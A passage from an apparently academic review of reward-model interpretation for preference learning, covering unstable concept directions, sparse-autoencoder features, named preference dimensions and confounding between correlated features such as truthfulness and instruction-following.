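The concept directions also depend on which language model writes the text. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical instructions for six concepts. The two models' directions were similar for creativity (a cosine of 0.95) and formatting (0.93), but less so for confidence (0.76). For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the same reward could appear to favour repetition when measured with one model's examples and penalise it when measured with the other's. Both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. Directions computed from two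 halves of the same model's text had cosines from 0.85 to 0.99, so sampling error does not explain the disagreement between models.

The direction of the shared reward is hard to describe reliably. Fitting it separately to two halves of 941 Community Alignment users gave vectors that pointed in fairly different directions, with a cosine of 0.37. But their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted choices almost equally well. Responses probably differ very little along many of the 4,096 dimensions, so the reward can change there without affecting its rankings. A description of the vector may therefore include much that doesn't affect which response it ranks higher.

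A similar difficulty arises with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an embedding as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Eldagla and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features and listed the 50 most important for each of the two rewards, shared and pretrained. On PRISM, the two lists had one feature in common, although the rewards' scores had a correlation of 0.63. On Community Alignment, the lists had two features in common and the correlation was 0.75.

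*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) contrasts two ways of finding named factors. Movva and colleagues (2025) worked from the bottom up, labelling features in datasets that people had already annotated. Wojtowicz and colleagues work from the top down, using a language model to list reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. The model then judges which of two options has more of each dimension. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches those judgments, so a person's weight on that direction has a name from the start.

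In a test of the method, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, making 20 choices each. Weights on the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights on the same number of random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Principal components, which have no names, did about as well for films and slightly worse for dilemmas, so using named dimensions did not reduce accuracy here. Both models in the main comparison had weights fitted to each participant separately, so the gain does not show that tastes were personal. A reward shared by all participants might have predicted the same choices.

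After each choice, participants could also correct the model by keeping or deleting what it had inferred about them, for instance that they like emotional depth. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not help for films, where the change of −0.7 points could be due to chance. People still preferred the corrected summaries of their film tastes, so their approval of a profile is not a reliable sign that it predicts their choices.

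For responses from language models, the method produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, actionability and emotional resonance. Together they covered 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% for dilemmas and 15% for films. These dimensions could still strongly affect people's choices, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test them with human participants.

### Correlated features

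Even when a factor is well named, people may be responding to something else. If truthful answers also tend to follow instructions well, a model can give weight to truthfulness when people care about instruction-following, and still predict their choices accurately as long as the two occur together. A causal interpretation requires knowing how people's choices would change if only one of these qualities changed.

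Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect with UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4's scores to define a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They chose training pairs so that the two scores had a given correlation, then tested ordinary reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

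| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Standard held-out accuracy, in the middle column, barely changes, so it does little to reveal the problem. The actual correlation between the two scores in UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary training on this dataset is close to the case in the third row.

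Personal factors are also harder to identify when people write their own prompts, because their goals influence both what they ask and which answers they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also like technical answers. A model trained on such data cannot easily separate the effect of the person's expertise from the effect of the topic.

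They simulated this with HH-RLHF, with one group of labellers judging helpfulness and another judging harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models were just under 55% accurate on the other group's type of prompt. Accuracy rose as the groups' prompts overlapped more. Giving the model separate outputs for the two goals also improved accuracy, as did adding a loss that discouraged it from encoding which goal a prompt came with. These remedies require knowing each labeller's goal, which preference datasets rarely record.

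Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to people at random, or deliberately varying one feature of a response at a time. PRISM's participants chose their own questions, so even if a personal weight improved predictions there, it could reflect what someone asks about as much as how they like to be answered.
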